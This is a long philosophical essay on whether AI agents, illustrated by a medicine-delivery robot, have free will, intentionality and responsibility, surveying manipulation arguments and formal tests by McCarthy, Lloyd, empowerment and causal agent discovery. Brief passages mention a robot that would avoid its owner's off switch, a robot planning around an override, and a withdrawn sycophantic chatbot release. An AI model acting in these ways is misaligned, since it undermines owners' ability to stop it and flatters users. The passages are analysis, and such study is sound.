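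Informational and causal theories won't be much of a problem for Keshet, because a thermometer's mercury also carries information about the temperature that causes it to rise. The teleosemantic theory is a stronger objection. Engineers gave the thermometer its job and chose the language model's training objective, but they didn't decide which of the model's internal states would track what. Training kept the states that reduced errors, which is more like how evolution gave animals eyes. If jobs of this kind are enough for representation, a model's internal states can be about things without anyone interpreting them.

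In his appendix, Keshet replies to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He writes that even if a transformer has a rich functional organisation, this does not establish that its states are meaningful *for it*. His definition of intrinsic intentionality thus requires both that a state be about something independently of outside interpreters and that it mean something to the system itself. Work on representation bears on whether models meet the first requirement. It is much less clear what could show that they meet the second, unless it is really a question about consciousness, which Keshet does not say. He stays neutral on what intentionality consists in and allows that it may be physical, but then he needs to explain which physical arrangements have it and why a transformer's does not. He usually writes that "there is no evidence" of meaning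 for the system, but his argument needs the stronger premise that the meaning is absent.

His case against self-attributed action is more plausible for a bare model than for an agent with a memory. The delivery robot leaves itself a note to resume the delivery at 40 percent, reads it an hour later, and checks whether the job is done. The note serves partly as a promise, but it may also be just another instruction, one that comes from the same machine. An experimenter could tell the robot that a different robot wrote the note and see whether it treats the unfinished delivery differently. If it doesn't, there is little reason to say it took the plan as its own.

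Keshet's example about promises suggests another test. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and Keshet says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers could show a model both passages, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether its later behaviour follows its answer. Some models would probably do better than others, and the architecture alone doesn't determine the result.

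### People made to order

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, consider a robot that has everything Keshet finds missing. They noticed that roboticists can answer any complaint that robots lack some capacity by promising it in the next generation. So in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they assume for the sake of argument that robots have consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on their values and identify with those that reasons best support. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible for what it does, because engineers gave it these capacities. They repeated the argument in a 2019 journal paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*.

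They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that autonomy depends partly on how a person came by her values. He supports this with a pair of cases. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, and he freely set out to get rid of those misgivings. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the murder he commits and that Sally is not responsible for hers, although the two reason in much the same way.

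Derk Pereboom used such cases to argue against compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr describe his argument in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). In each of four versions, Professor Plum kills a person called White for selfish reasons. The right-hand column adds the nearest, though inexact, equivalents for an AI agent.

| Case | Source of Plum's egoistic reasoning | Rough equivalent in an AI agent |
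|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates | An engineer alters the model's internal activity while it is planning |
| 2 | Manipulators program him in advance | A developer trains the model to have certain goals |
| 3 | An egoistic society brings him up that way | The model picks up attitudes from text that people wrote |
| 4 | An ordinary deterministic world with no manipulators | The plan follows from the program and its inputs, and nobody intended it |

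In case 1, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For example, his reasoning responds to reasons, and he has no higher-order objection to his motives. Yet he does not seem responsible. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. If determinism is true, everyone is in the same position as Plum in case 4. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

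In Mele's zygote case, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the present state of the world to create a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie, whose actions will bring the event about. Nobody interferes with him after that, by brain surgery or any other means. If Ernie does not act freely, it is hard to see why a man with the same genes, upbringing and thoughts would act freely just because no goddess had planned him.

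A new robot is more like Ernie than Sally, because neither the robot nor Ernie had earlier values that someone could erase. The match isn't perfect, since a manufacturer wants a robot that delivers things reliably and can't foresee what it will encounter in a corridor this afternoon, whereas Diana foresees Ernie's act.

Anyone who says an agent isn't free because people designed it also has to consider whether humans are free, since the argument from these cases is about humans. Pereboom accepts that humans lack the control that responsibility requires. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he concedes that a special power of agents to cause their own acts might supply this control, but he thinks such a power conflicts with the best physical theories. He argues that life without this kind of free will might even be better. In his view, a robot and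 its owner both lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns against treating the question of what control responsibility requires as the same question as whether free will is compatible with determinism.

Adding chance does not obviously make a manipulated agent more responsible. In a case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from one of Mele's, manipulators change a kind woman called Paru in much the same way as the psychologists changed Sally. Paru dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker, and nothing determines whether she will choose to kill one, choose to kill the other, or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. She had alternatives in the strictest sense, but she still seems no more responsible than Sally. A robot that picks at random among outputs that its trained values favour is in a similar position, which supports Keshet's point about sampling.

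### What compatibilists say in reply

Some compatibilists say that the manipulated person *is* responsible. Harry Frankfurt wrote that how freely someone acts does "not depend on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with case 4, where an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. He then uses Pereboom's own claims of "no relevant difference" between the cases to argue that the same is true in case 1. At best, this leaves open whether Plum is responsible, but that is enough to stop Pereboom's argument from proving that nobody is free.

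Other hard-liners suggest that people excuse the victim because they are so angry with the manipulators. De Marco and Cyr discuss a case with no manipulator, in which an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie overnight in the way the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie doesn't seem responsible either, anger at a manipulator can't explain that judgement.

McKenna also proposes that Sally is as responsible for the killing she commits as Chuck is for his, but responsible for less overall, since Chuck also made himself into a killer. The distinction fits the robot, which might be answerable for turning back at 12 percent charge but not at all for caring about batteries.

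Compatibilists who take a soft line look for a difference between manipulated people and ordinary ones. Some point to the manipulator's intentions, and others to the way the manipulation bypassed the person's capacity to assess and shape her own values. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a directly manipulated person does not exercise intentional agency at all. By his reasoning, if an engineer edited a robot's plan halfway through, the resulting behavior would not be the robot's own act. But the fact that engineers built a robot would not imply that it never acts.

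Bypassing explains Sally's case but not Ernie's, since Diana finishes her work before he has any capacities to bypass. This is also a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, because an engineered history can mean either a robot's first training, which resembles Ernie's origin, or a later update that overwrites values the robot already has, which resembles what happened to Sally. Intuitions about brainwashing support their conclusion much better for the update than for the first training.

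*Against Coercion* (2026) draws on the philosophical debate about manipulation to explain when a digital agent changes freely. If an agent modifies its own architecture in response to experience, the change is free as long as it fits the agent's values and leaves intact its "Personality Frame", which consists of basic reasoning capacities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. A robot that became more patient after several spilled glasses of water could meet this condition. But the condition applies only to changes and takes the agent's original values as given, just as Ernie, the man a goddess designs in Alfred Mele's thought experiment, must start from the values he was given.

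Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers adult-like agents who have only just come into existence and have never done anything. The question is whether a responsible agent must have the right kind of history or only lack the wrong kind. If lacking the wrong kind is enough, a newly made agent could be responsible for its first act. No human starts out this way, but a new robot comes close when a company first switches it on.

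### Endorsement, and what training could produce

Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy who takes over the values of his tyrannical soldier father and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he begins to question what he is doing, goes through an identity crisis and ends up a peace activist. He did not choose the values he grew up with, but his later life seems his own because he examined them and could reject them.

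Frankfurt bases his account of freedom on this kind of reflection, in which people form desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Suppose two drug addicts crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wants not to act on it, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he does not identify with. The other is glad to have the craving and wants to act on it. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even if he could not have resisted. Frankfurt calls an agent a "wanton" if it never cares which of its desires moves it to act.

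Training by reward makes wantons by default. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including fluent text about the agent's deepest values if the graders like such text. Chai and Railton mention a ChatGPT release that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it agreeable had made it sycophantic. Suppose the household robot has picked up a similar tendency to praise its owner's bad decisions. To be capable of endorsement in Frankfurt's sense, it would need to represent this tendency as its own, accept or reject it, and behave differently as a result. A researcher could show the robot its logs and ask whether it wants to be like that. If it says no but still flatters the owner the next day, it has not rejected the tendency in this sense.

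Written principles look more promising. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and the developers then train it on the results. The model is at least applying a standard to its own behaviour, as the reluctant addict does, but it may do so mechanically, without endorsing the standard. A better sign would be that it also uses the principles to correct itself in situations the training never covered, and that it can find fault with a principle when someone gives it a good argument. A model that agreed with every principle whatever anyone said, or dropped a principle whenever a user objected, would not be reflecting on them.

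The training would also have produced the agent's endorsement of its goals. Frankfurt thinks the origin of an endorsement is irrelevant. Mele disagrees, citing the case of Sally, who wholeheartedly endorses the murderous values implanted in her.

### Responding to reasons, and owning the response

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus less on an agent's view of its desires than on the process that produces its actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that this process must be responsive to reasons. Through it, the agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that an outsider can understand, and in at least some circumstances must act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

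One can check the delivery robot against this by changing its situation. It should deliver first if the patient needs the dose within the hour, or if a neighbour offers to carry the robot to the charger afterwards. A new carpet colour should not affect its choice. Its choices across these situations must also make sense together. A robot that hurries when the patient can wait thirty minutes, but not when she can wait only ten, isn't treating the urgency of her need as a reason.

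Keshet thinks transformers fail here too. Replying to compatibilists in his appendix, he accepts that free will may be compatible with determinism but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a transformer does. As it stands, this contrast is false, because people respond to reasons even though their neurons follow chemistry. He could fairly suspect that a model responds to urgent-sounding *words* rather than to the emergency itself. An experimenter could test this by describing the same emergency in flat language and by putting the word "urgent" into a message about curtains. Training by reward can push a model towards tracking the emergency, but only if the tasks and scoring are good enough that tracking the word does not earn the same reward.

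Fischer and Ravizza add a condition of ownership, which puts them among the philosophers who think an agent's history matters. The process that leads to an action must be the agent's own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she has to see that her choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Her evidence has to support this view of herself. Children typically acquire it as adults hold them to account.

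A few thousand training examples could teach a robot to say "I take responsibility for the late medicine," but it is harder to give the robot evidence that it is responsible. It can learn from its records that its choices have effects, but not so easily that it is a fair target of blame, because people don't agree that it is, and if Keshet is right the belief would be false. Developers cannot fix this by writing in the model's principles that it is responsible, since a belief they simply inserted would not rest on the right sort of evidence.

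### What present systems have

Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, describe agency as a profile across seven dimensions rather than a yes-or-no property. The dimensions are representing the world and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle scores low, as does a robot vacuum that maps the room and checks for dust.

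Current language-model agents score much higher. An agent asked to get a cinema ticket may check the listings and reviews, consider what the user liked before, and buy the ticket, all without being told these steps. Chai and Railton credit these systems with goals that guide decisions and with the ability to simulate and compare plans, but consider their answers to "What if?" questions still rather shallow. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect, and so can only simulate a trait such as supportiveness. They sound too certain about the self, since they also say that how to understand an AI agent's self and its unity is an unsolved problem.

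Chai and Railton do not think that an agent, by definition, has its goals set by others. People and other animals revise their goals as well as their plans, which helps them cope when circumstances change. Chai and Railton compare training with bringing up a child. From the age of three or four, children in many cultures resist requests from adults that they think are harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton argue that AI agents will also need some independent judgement to be safe when nobody is supervising them. They find today's constitutions limited, partly because people write them entirely for people.

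A robot that refused an order to withhold the medicine would be a bit like such a child, because its refusal would come from its training, as the child's comes partly from her upbringing. But the child can later question what her parents taught her, as the soldier's son eventually did. The robot can write itself a note about its doubts, but in most current systems its weights stay the same until the manufacturer changes them.

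## Formal accounts of modelling and controlling one's own future

The delivery robot compared two futures before it turned back, regardless of who set its goals. Several researchers have tried to define this ability precisely enough that an engineer could check a program for it. A good way to judge their definitions is to see which simple devices meet them, because a definition that a thermostat meets doesn't distinguish the robot from a thermostat.

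### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that useful robots would need free will, which engineers would have to design into them. McCarthy (2000) took the sentence "I can, but I won't" from a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy, and looked for a sense in which it could be literally true of a deterministic machine.

McCarthy treats the world as a network of devices that follow fixed rules and send each other signals. To find out what a device *can* do, he cuts its output wires and asks whether any sequence of signals on those wires would produce a given result. To find out what it *will* do, he leaves the wires connected and works out what the rules lead to. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds up the numbers that devices A and B send it. A's rules make it send a 2, and B's make it send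 nothing. If A sent a 1 instead, the counter would go to 1, so A can bring the counter to 1 but won't. B can't, because A's 2 takes the counter past 1 whatever B sends, and the counter never goes down.

In this sense even a thermostat can leave the heating off in a freezing room, but it won't. McCarthy accepts such results, because what a device can do depends on its place in the network and not on what is inside it. What it can do also depends on where we draw the boundary between it and the rest of the world. If we draw a person's boundary at his joints, he can jump over a building, since some motion of his joints would carry him over it. If we draw it at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned how. If we draw it further in, at an imagined "organ of will", he can't dial the President's private number, because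 he doesn't know it. If we drew it as narrowly as possible, he could do only what he actually does.

McCarthy thought that several of these senses were useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. This is close to List's view that "can" carries an unspoken "in view of". A defender of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument will say that only the narrowest sense matters for freedom, and the formalism does not refute this. But McCarthy explains why a planning program needs a wider sense. Until it has computed which action it will take, it has to treat every action it could output as available.

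The 2000 paper separates having choices from knowing about them. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes the decision process itself. A system has this simple kind of free will if it works out its possible actions and their consequences, and then does whichever action has the consequences it prefers. Let Result(a, s) be the situation that the system expects if it does *a* in situation *s*. For two actions, the rule is

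Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the system prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

For the delivery robot, Result(recharge, now) is a situation in which the dose is late but the robot still works, and Result(deliver, now) is one in which the dose is on time but the robot is stranded. These results leave open which action the robot will take, and its preference between them then determines the action. So a deterministic machine can use a theory with a branching future to decide what to do.

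In this account, the alternatives are in the agent's own model. This helps with a case that was a problem for List's account, the robot whose low temperature setting makes it recharge on every run. The robot's macro-state leaves only one outcome open, but the robot still works out what would happen if it went on to the bedroom, so McCarthy can say that it chooses. The drawback is that the model may be wrong. The driver who compares two mountain roads, not knowing that a landslide has blocked one, exercises free will in the 2005 sense although only one road is open to her.

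Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on how it is built and not just on what it does. One of his examples is tic-tac-toe. A program that looks ahead at the results of its moves has free will in this sense. The game has so few positions that another program could make exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table, but that program would not have free will. A blink reflex doesn't have it either, whereas an animal that weighed the advantages of pushing through some bushes against the danger to its eyes would.

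Chess programs that look ahead also pass McCarthy's test, so he disagrees with List, who denies them free will because one can explain them without mentioning choice. McCarthy accepted a low standard. He thought that free will comes in degrees, with none in a car, a minimal amount in a chess program and a lot in a person, and that researchers should start with the simplest case. He left praise and blame out of his account.

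It is hard to tell by inspection whether a language model naming a next step is more like a search or a lookup table, since it is not strictly either. An experiment McCarthy proposed for apes could be adapted to test this. An ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and the prize then bounces off six baffles. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, which gives 64 arrangements. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then solves the other 32 without trial and error, it probably predicts the bounces. A robot could face similar tests with unfamiliar chargers and corridors. The experimenter would have to pick cases where likely rules of thumb, such as "always recharge below 15 percent", give the wrong answer.

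By contrast, Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, holds that an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. His example is an agent that drives when it rains, cycles under a grey sky and walks in sunshine. Occasionally an internal switch goes off, for reasons the agent may not know, and it picks at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying put. A thermostat that could override its normal setting with a random one would also meet this definition. The definition is also open to Keshet's objection that a random draw adds indeterminacy but not authorship.

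### Why no decider can always predict its own decision

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, built a mathematical argument on the idea that a decider doesn't know its decision until it has made it. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, has a system put four questions to itself:

1. **Am I a decider?** A decider takes in information, processes it and issues a decision. Even a thermostat does this.
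2. **Do I use recursive reasoning?** This covers any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate.
3. **Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?**
4. **Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?**

A system that can honestly answer yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will, but the test doesn't establish that the belief is true. Lloyd adds that any system that answers yes to all four questions is lying, because no such system can always predict what it will decide.

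To see why, suppose that the delivery robot must announce whether it will recharge or deliver, and is programmed to then do the opposite. Let *a* be 1 if it announces "recharge" and 0 if it announces "deliver", and number the actions in the same way. The robot's action is then 1 − *a*, so the announcement is correct only if *a* = 1 − *a*. That requires *a* to be one half, but *a* can only be 0 or 1, so the robot can't announce its action correctly even with more memory or a faster computer.

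An engineer who reads the program can still predict correctly what the robot will do. She sees that it will announce "recharge" and then head for the bedroom, so she writes down "bedroom" and keeps it hidden from the robot. But if the robot had to defy her prediction and she had to show it the prediction first, she would fail just as the robot does, because the decision would depend on the prediction.

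Since hardly anyone gives robots such instructions, this may look like a trick. Lloyd uses the same trick to prove something general. Suppose that a program *f* could predict every decider's answer to every yes-or-no question. Number the deciders and the questions and put the answers in a table. The top left corner might look like this, with invented answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
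|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

We can now use *f* to build a decider that reads down the diagonal and always gives the opposite answer: no, yes, no, and so on. Its answer differs from decider 1's on question 1, from decider 2's on question 2, and likewise for every other decider. So it can't be in the table, even though the table contains every decider. In symbols, the new decider *g* follows the rule g(k) = NOT f(k, k). On the question with its own number, *g* answers NOT f(g, g), but f(g, g) should be a correct prediction of that answer. This contradiction means that *f* can't exist.

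Alan Turing proved in a similar way that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. A real robot can't deliberate for ever, so Lloyd adds a version with a time limit. If every decider must answer within *T* steps, and failing to answer in time counts as "no", then a general method can predict every decision. But for some decisions it needs more than *T* steps, because otherwise *g* could finish in time too and the contradiction would return. Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision is less efficient than simply making it.

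This helps explain why a choice feels open. A decider that is still comparing its options can't in general know the result in advance, so each option still seems possible to it, even if the process is deterministic. Lloyd describes his lunches at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

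The theorem shows only that no method works for all decisions, not that any particular decision is unpredictable. The delivery robot could know that it will recharge when its battery is at 12 percent. It could then honestly answer "usually" to the fourth question, so Lloyd's remark about lying is fair only if the question is about every decision. Researchers can measure how often a language model correctly predicts its own behavior.

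The theorem also doesn't show that the choice is free. A compulsive gambler may not know whether he will place another bet until he has placed it, but that doesn't make the bet any freer. List does not require unpredictability for free will. Lloyd leaves the question open, saying that a compatibilist can take the result as justifying a central feature of free will and an incompatibilist can take it as explaining an illusion.

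Philosophers use *sourcehood* to mean being the true origin of what one does. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) takes up Lloyd's argument and asks whether sourcehood has a sensible computational definition. If nobody can work out a robot's decision without repeating the robot's computation, the robot seems to contribute something that its past did not already supply in finished form. But a program that makes no choices, such as one that scrambles a number a billion times, may also have no shortcut.

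Lloyd's thermostat fails the test because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself. By his own account, a phone's operating system does seem to pass, because it runs on a general-purpose computer, sets aside memory for itself as well as for the apps, and cannot determine how it will divide the processor's time without running the calculation. Lloyd accepts this and says that the phone need not be conscious, but most people will conclude that the test detects something much more common than free will. A box that prints "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions is cheating, though Lloyd says it hurts only itself. That is fine if a system gives itself the test in private, but it makes the answers useless as evidence to anyone else, particularly when they come from a language model trained on what people say about their own choices.

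### How much an agent could change what it will sense

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it as the amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time. If *A* is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and *S* is what it senses afterwards, then

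Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later sensor reading, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's action. The difference is the information the action carries about the reading. "Max over p(a)" means that we choose the probability distribution over actions that makes this difference largest.

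If each action has exactly one result, this simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. For example, the delivery robot might be on a floor of square tiles. It senses only which tile it is on, and it can move north, south, east or west or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Where the robot is | Tiles within reach in one step | Empowerment | Tiles within reach in two steps | Empowerment |
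|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Anywhere, with a flat battery | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the five actions run into walls and so have the same result as staying put. On the open floor, the 25 possible two-step sequences reach only 13 tiles, because going north and then east ends on the same tile as going east and then north.

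Klyubin and his colleagues mapped a ten-by-ten maze in this way, looking five steps ahead. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). The squares with the highest empowerment were also, on average, closer to all the other squares, although the calculation covered only each square's neighbourhood. Salge and colleagues warn that this needn't hold in general, since the world just beyond the horizon may be quite different.

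Empowerment depends on an agent's sensors as much as on its motors. Another of these grid worlds has a box in the middle of the floor. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, the box makes no difference to empowerment. If the agent can also sense the box, empowerment is higher near it, because routes that end on the same tile may leave the box in different places. A box that won't move blocks the agent's way and lowers the empowerment of the tiles around it, whether or not the agent can sense it. Giving the delivery robot a camera could therefore increase its empowerment even if its motors stayed the same.

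The choice of horizon can also change the scores. One step ahead, a robot in the middle of a tiny room scores the same as one in an open field, provided the neighbouring tiles are free. The delivery robot in the bedroom with 7 percent of its battery left would also still score 2.32 bits one step ahead if there were floor on all sides. Only a much longer horizon would show that it could now choose only where to run out of power. But if the horizon is so long that the agent can reach every tile from every other, all tiles score the same and the measure can't distinguish good positions from bad ones.

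*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes empowerment as how much influence an agent has over its future. This is accurate if it means the influence the agent could exert. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which relates empowerment to the energy it requires, calls it a measure of possibility, not of actual reward. The original calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits a person who watches what a robot does and reacts. The policy that would give the person the most influence is still used only to score the situation, not to predict what the person will do.

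A system can have empowerment without controlling outcomes in the sense of choosing actions for their predicted results. A robot vacuum that predicts nothing, but has the same five moves and position sensor as the delivery robot, also scores 2.32 bits on the open floor. A thermostat scores above zero too, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it will read later. Almost anything with a working motor and a sensor has some empowerment, so empowerment is a poor test of whether something is an agent. Like McCarthy's first sense of "can", it describes an agent's position in the world.

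An agent can also estimate its empowerment from its world model and move to wherever the estimate is highest. Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent has a built-in aversion to death, since a dead agent has zero empowerment. A robot delivering medicine would turn back to recharge, but it might then never make the delivery, because it would have fewer options in a bedroom at the far end of the house. It would also have a reason to avoid its owner's off switch if its planning horizon were long enough to include it, but that wouldn't give it any control over the switch. McCarthy, who had a rougher way of ranking situations by how much an agent can achieve from them, noticed that people sometimes want *fewer* options, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love until death do them part.

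### Would it have acted differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, even though it stops the water completely, because the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

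Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

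and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter can now move the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, or change the ice, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Either change reverses the odds. If the mouse learns of the change and switches direction, it passes the test.

Empowerment would not capture this at all. On this ice, the mouse's choice carries only 0.19 bits of information about where it will end up. Moving the cheese doesn't change that figure, because the formula contains no goals. Making the ice reverse three moves out of four doesn't change it either, because a move that usually goes the wrong way is just as informative as one that usually goes the right way.

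The method can also identify what an agent wants for its own sake. If the experimenter breaks the connection between where the mouse goes and whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also test whether a system is merely reacting by removing all the effects of its choice. Changes to the ice or the cheese should then make no difference to what the mouse chooses, and a system that still responds to them is not choosing its actions for their effects.

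The experimenter could rewire the delivery robot's charger so that docking drains the battery, and let the robot learn the effect of the change. An agent in this sense would stop going to the charger, while the vacuum would keep docking until its battery was empty.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a heater starts to cool the room. An ordinary thermostat keeps behaving as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and won't adapt to new effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness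 from whatever made them.

A language-model agent's weights are frozen too, but telling it that the charger now drains batteries may be enough to change its plan. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. The robot should also count as an agent if it responds appropriately to a wide range of such changes, even if its policy can be described as a fixed rule for turning text, including what it is told about those changes, into actions.

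They also apply the method to a system whose decisions a person may override. In general, a system choosing the best policy should account for how the override works. An experimenter could therefore tell the delivery robot that its owner is going to stop it outside the bedroom, and see whether it picks another route. If it does, the possibility of an override affects its plans. This falls short of control over its own continuation, because the robot can plan around the owner's decision without having any influence on it.

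The method is guaranteed to find all the agents and no false ones only under strong assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice for its goals and that the experimenter can change any part of the system in a way the agents can learn about. Language models often choose badly, so a model may fail the test just because it didn't work out what the change implied.

Some very simple devices pass this test. A thermostat would pass if it detected that the room gets colder each time it calls for heat and then reversed its rule, which would take only a few lines of code. It would fail McCarthy's test because it never compares two futures. The tic-tac-toe program that looks ahead does compare futures, so it passes McCarthy's test, but it fails this one. If three in a row became a losing position, the program would keep trying to get three in a row until somebody edited its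 rules.

| Device, taken by itself | McCarthy: compares predicted results | Lloyd: honest yes, yes, yes, no | Kenton and colleagues: adapts to new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | no | no | no |
| Thermostat that reverses its rule | no | no | yes |
| Tic-tac-toe by table | no | no | no |
| Tic-tac-toe by looking ahead | yes | no | no |
| Delivery robot | yes, if its forecasts guide its choice | probably | yes, if it uses what it learns about the change |

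The delivery robot is the only device here that might pass all three tests. A system that passed them would compare futures, model itself and adjust to new consequences, which together come fairly close to what people mean by planning. The tests don't establish whose goals the system is pursuing, or whether it is what Farnsworth, in a paper that List cites, calls a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist through and for one another.

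### Where the agent ends and the world begins

The verdicts in the table are for each device "taken by itself", which requires a decision about what to count as part of the device. An ordinary thermostat fails the causal test, but the thermostat and its designers together pass it. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such decisions are unavoidable. They base agency on four properties, including having a boundary with the environment and being the source of one's own actions. They argue that deciding whether a system has any of the four requires an ultimately arbitrary commitment. Together these commitments make up a reference frame, and a system is an agent only relative to such a frame.

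The boundary also affects how much control a system appears to have. The robot with the override drives to the charger when its battery is below 15 percent, whatever its language model writes. If we draw the boundary around the whole machine and count motor commands as its actions, it has 2.32 bits of empowerment on the open floor. If we draw it around the language model, the model has zero empowerment over where the robot goes. But the model still writes different plans when it reads different battery levels. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for how much an agent's observations can change its actions, and contrast it with empowerment, which is how much its actions can change its observations. The language model has plasticity without empowerment, so judging its power only by how sensibly its plans respond to the battery would be misleading.

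*Agency in Physics* (2020), an earlier paper, went further, claiming that when we speak of an agent, we ignore some of the physical links between the events we are describing. A physicist who writes that "an agent" compresses a gas leaves out whatever moved the piston, which could be a person or the wind. On this view, when we say that the delivery robot was free to go either way, we leave out what made it turn back.

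*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that agency arises only in systems capable of the highest.

The objection seems hasty. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, there is a right answer. Likewise, once we exclude the thermostat's designers, whether it would adapt to a broken heater is a matter of fact. It would be worrying if every frame were equally good.

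McCarthy argued that our usual division of the world into people and things has an objective and usually preferred status. He imagined two Martians looking at a room full of people. One sees separate people, while the other treats all the heads as one device and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can point out that each head exchanges far more signals with its own body than with the other heads, and that the heads will leave with their own bodies when the meeting ends. McCarthy supported this with a counting argument. Of all the possible machines of a given size, only a few can be split into two parts that exchange few signals, so a machine that can be split this way is very unlikely to have a second split that is equally good.

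Kenton and colleagues give an example where a bad choice of frame leads to a practical mistake. Some learning programs consist of an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, these are two agents with different aims, since the actor only follows the critic's estimates and the critic only tries to make them accurate. In a coarser description, they form one agent that is trying to influence the world. Both descriptions are correct, but an analyst who uses the detailed one and treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world.

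McCarthy's counting argument works less well for the delivery robot than for people in a room. The robot's language model may run in a data centre and serve thousands of other robots at the same time, and it exchanges at least as much information with the software there as with the robot's wheels. The model was trained in a third place. If "the robot" includes the manufacturer's training process, the causal test will easily identify an agent, but that agent will include the manufacturer.

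## Experiments on what language models know and control about themselves

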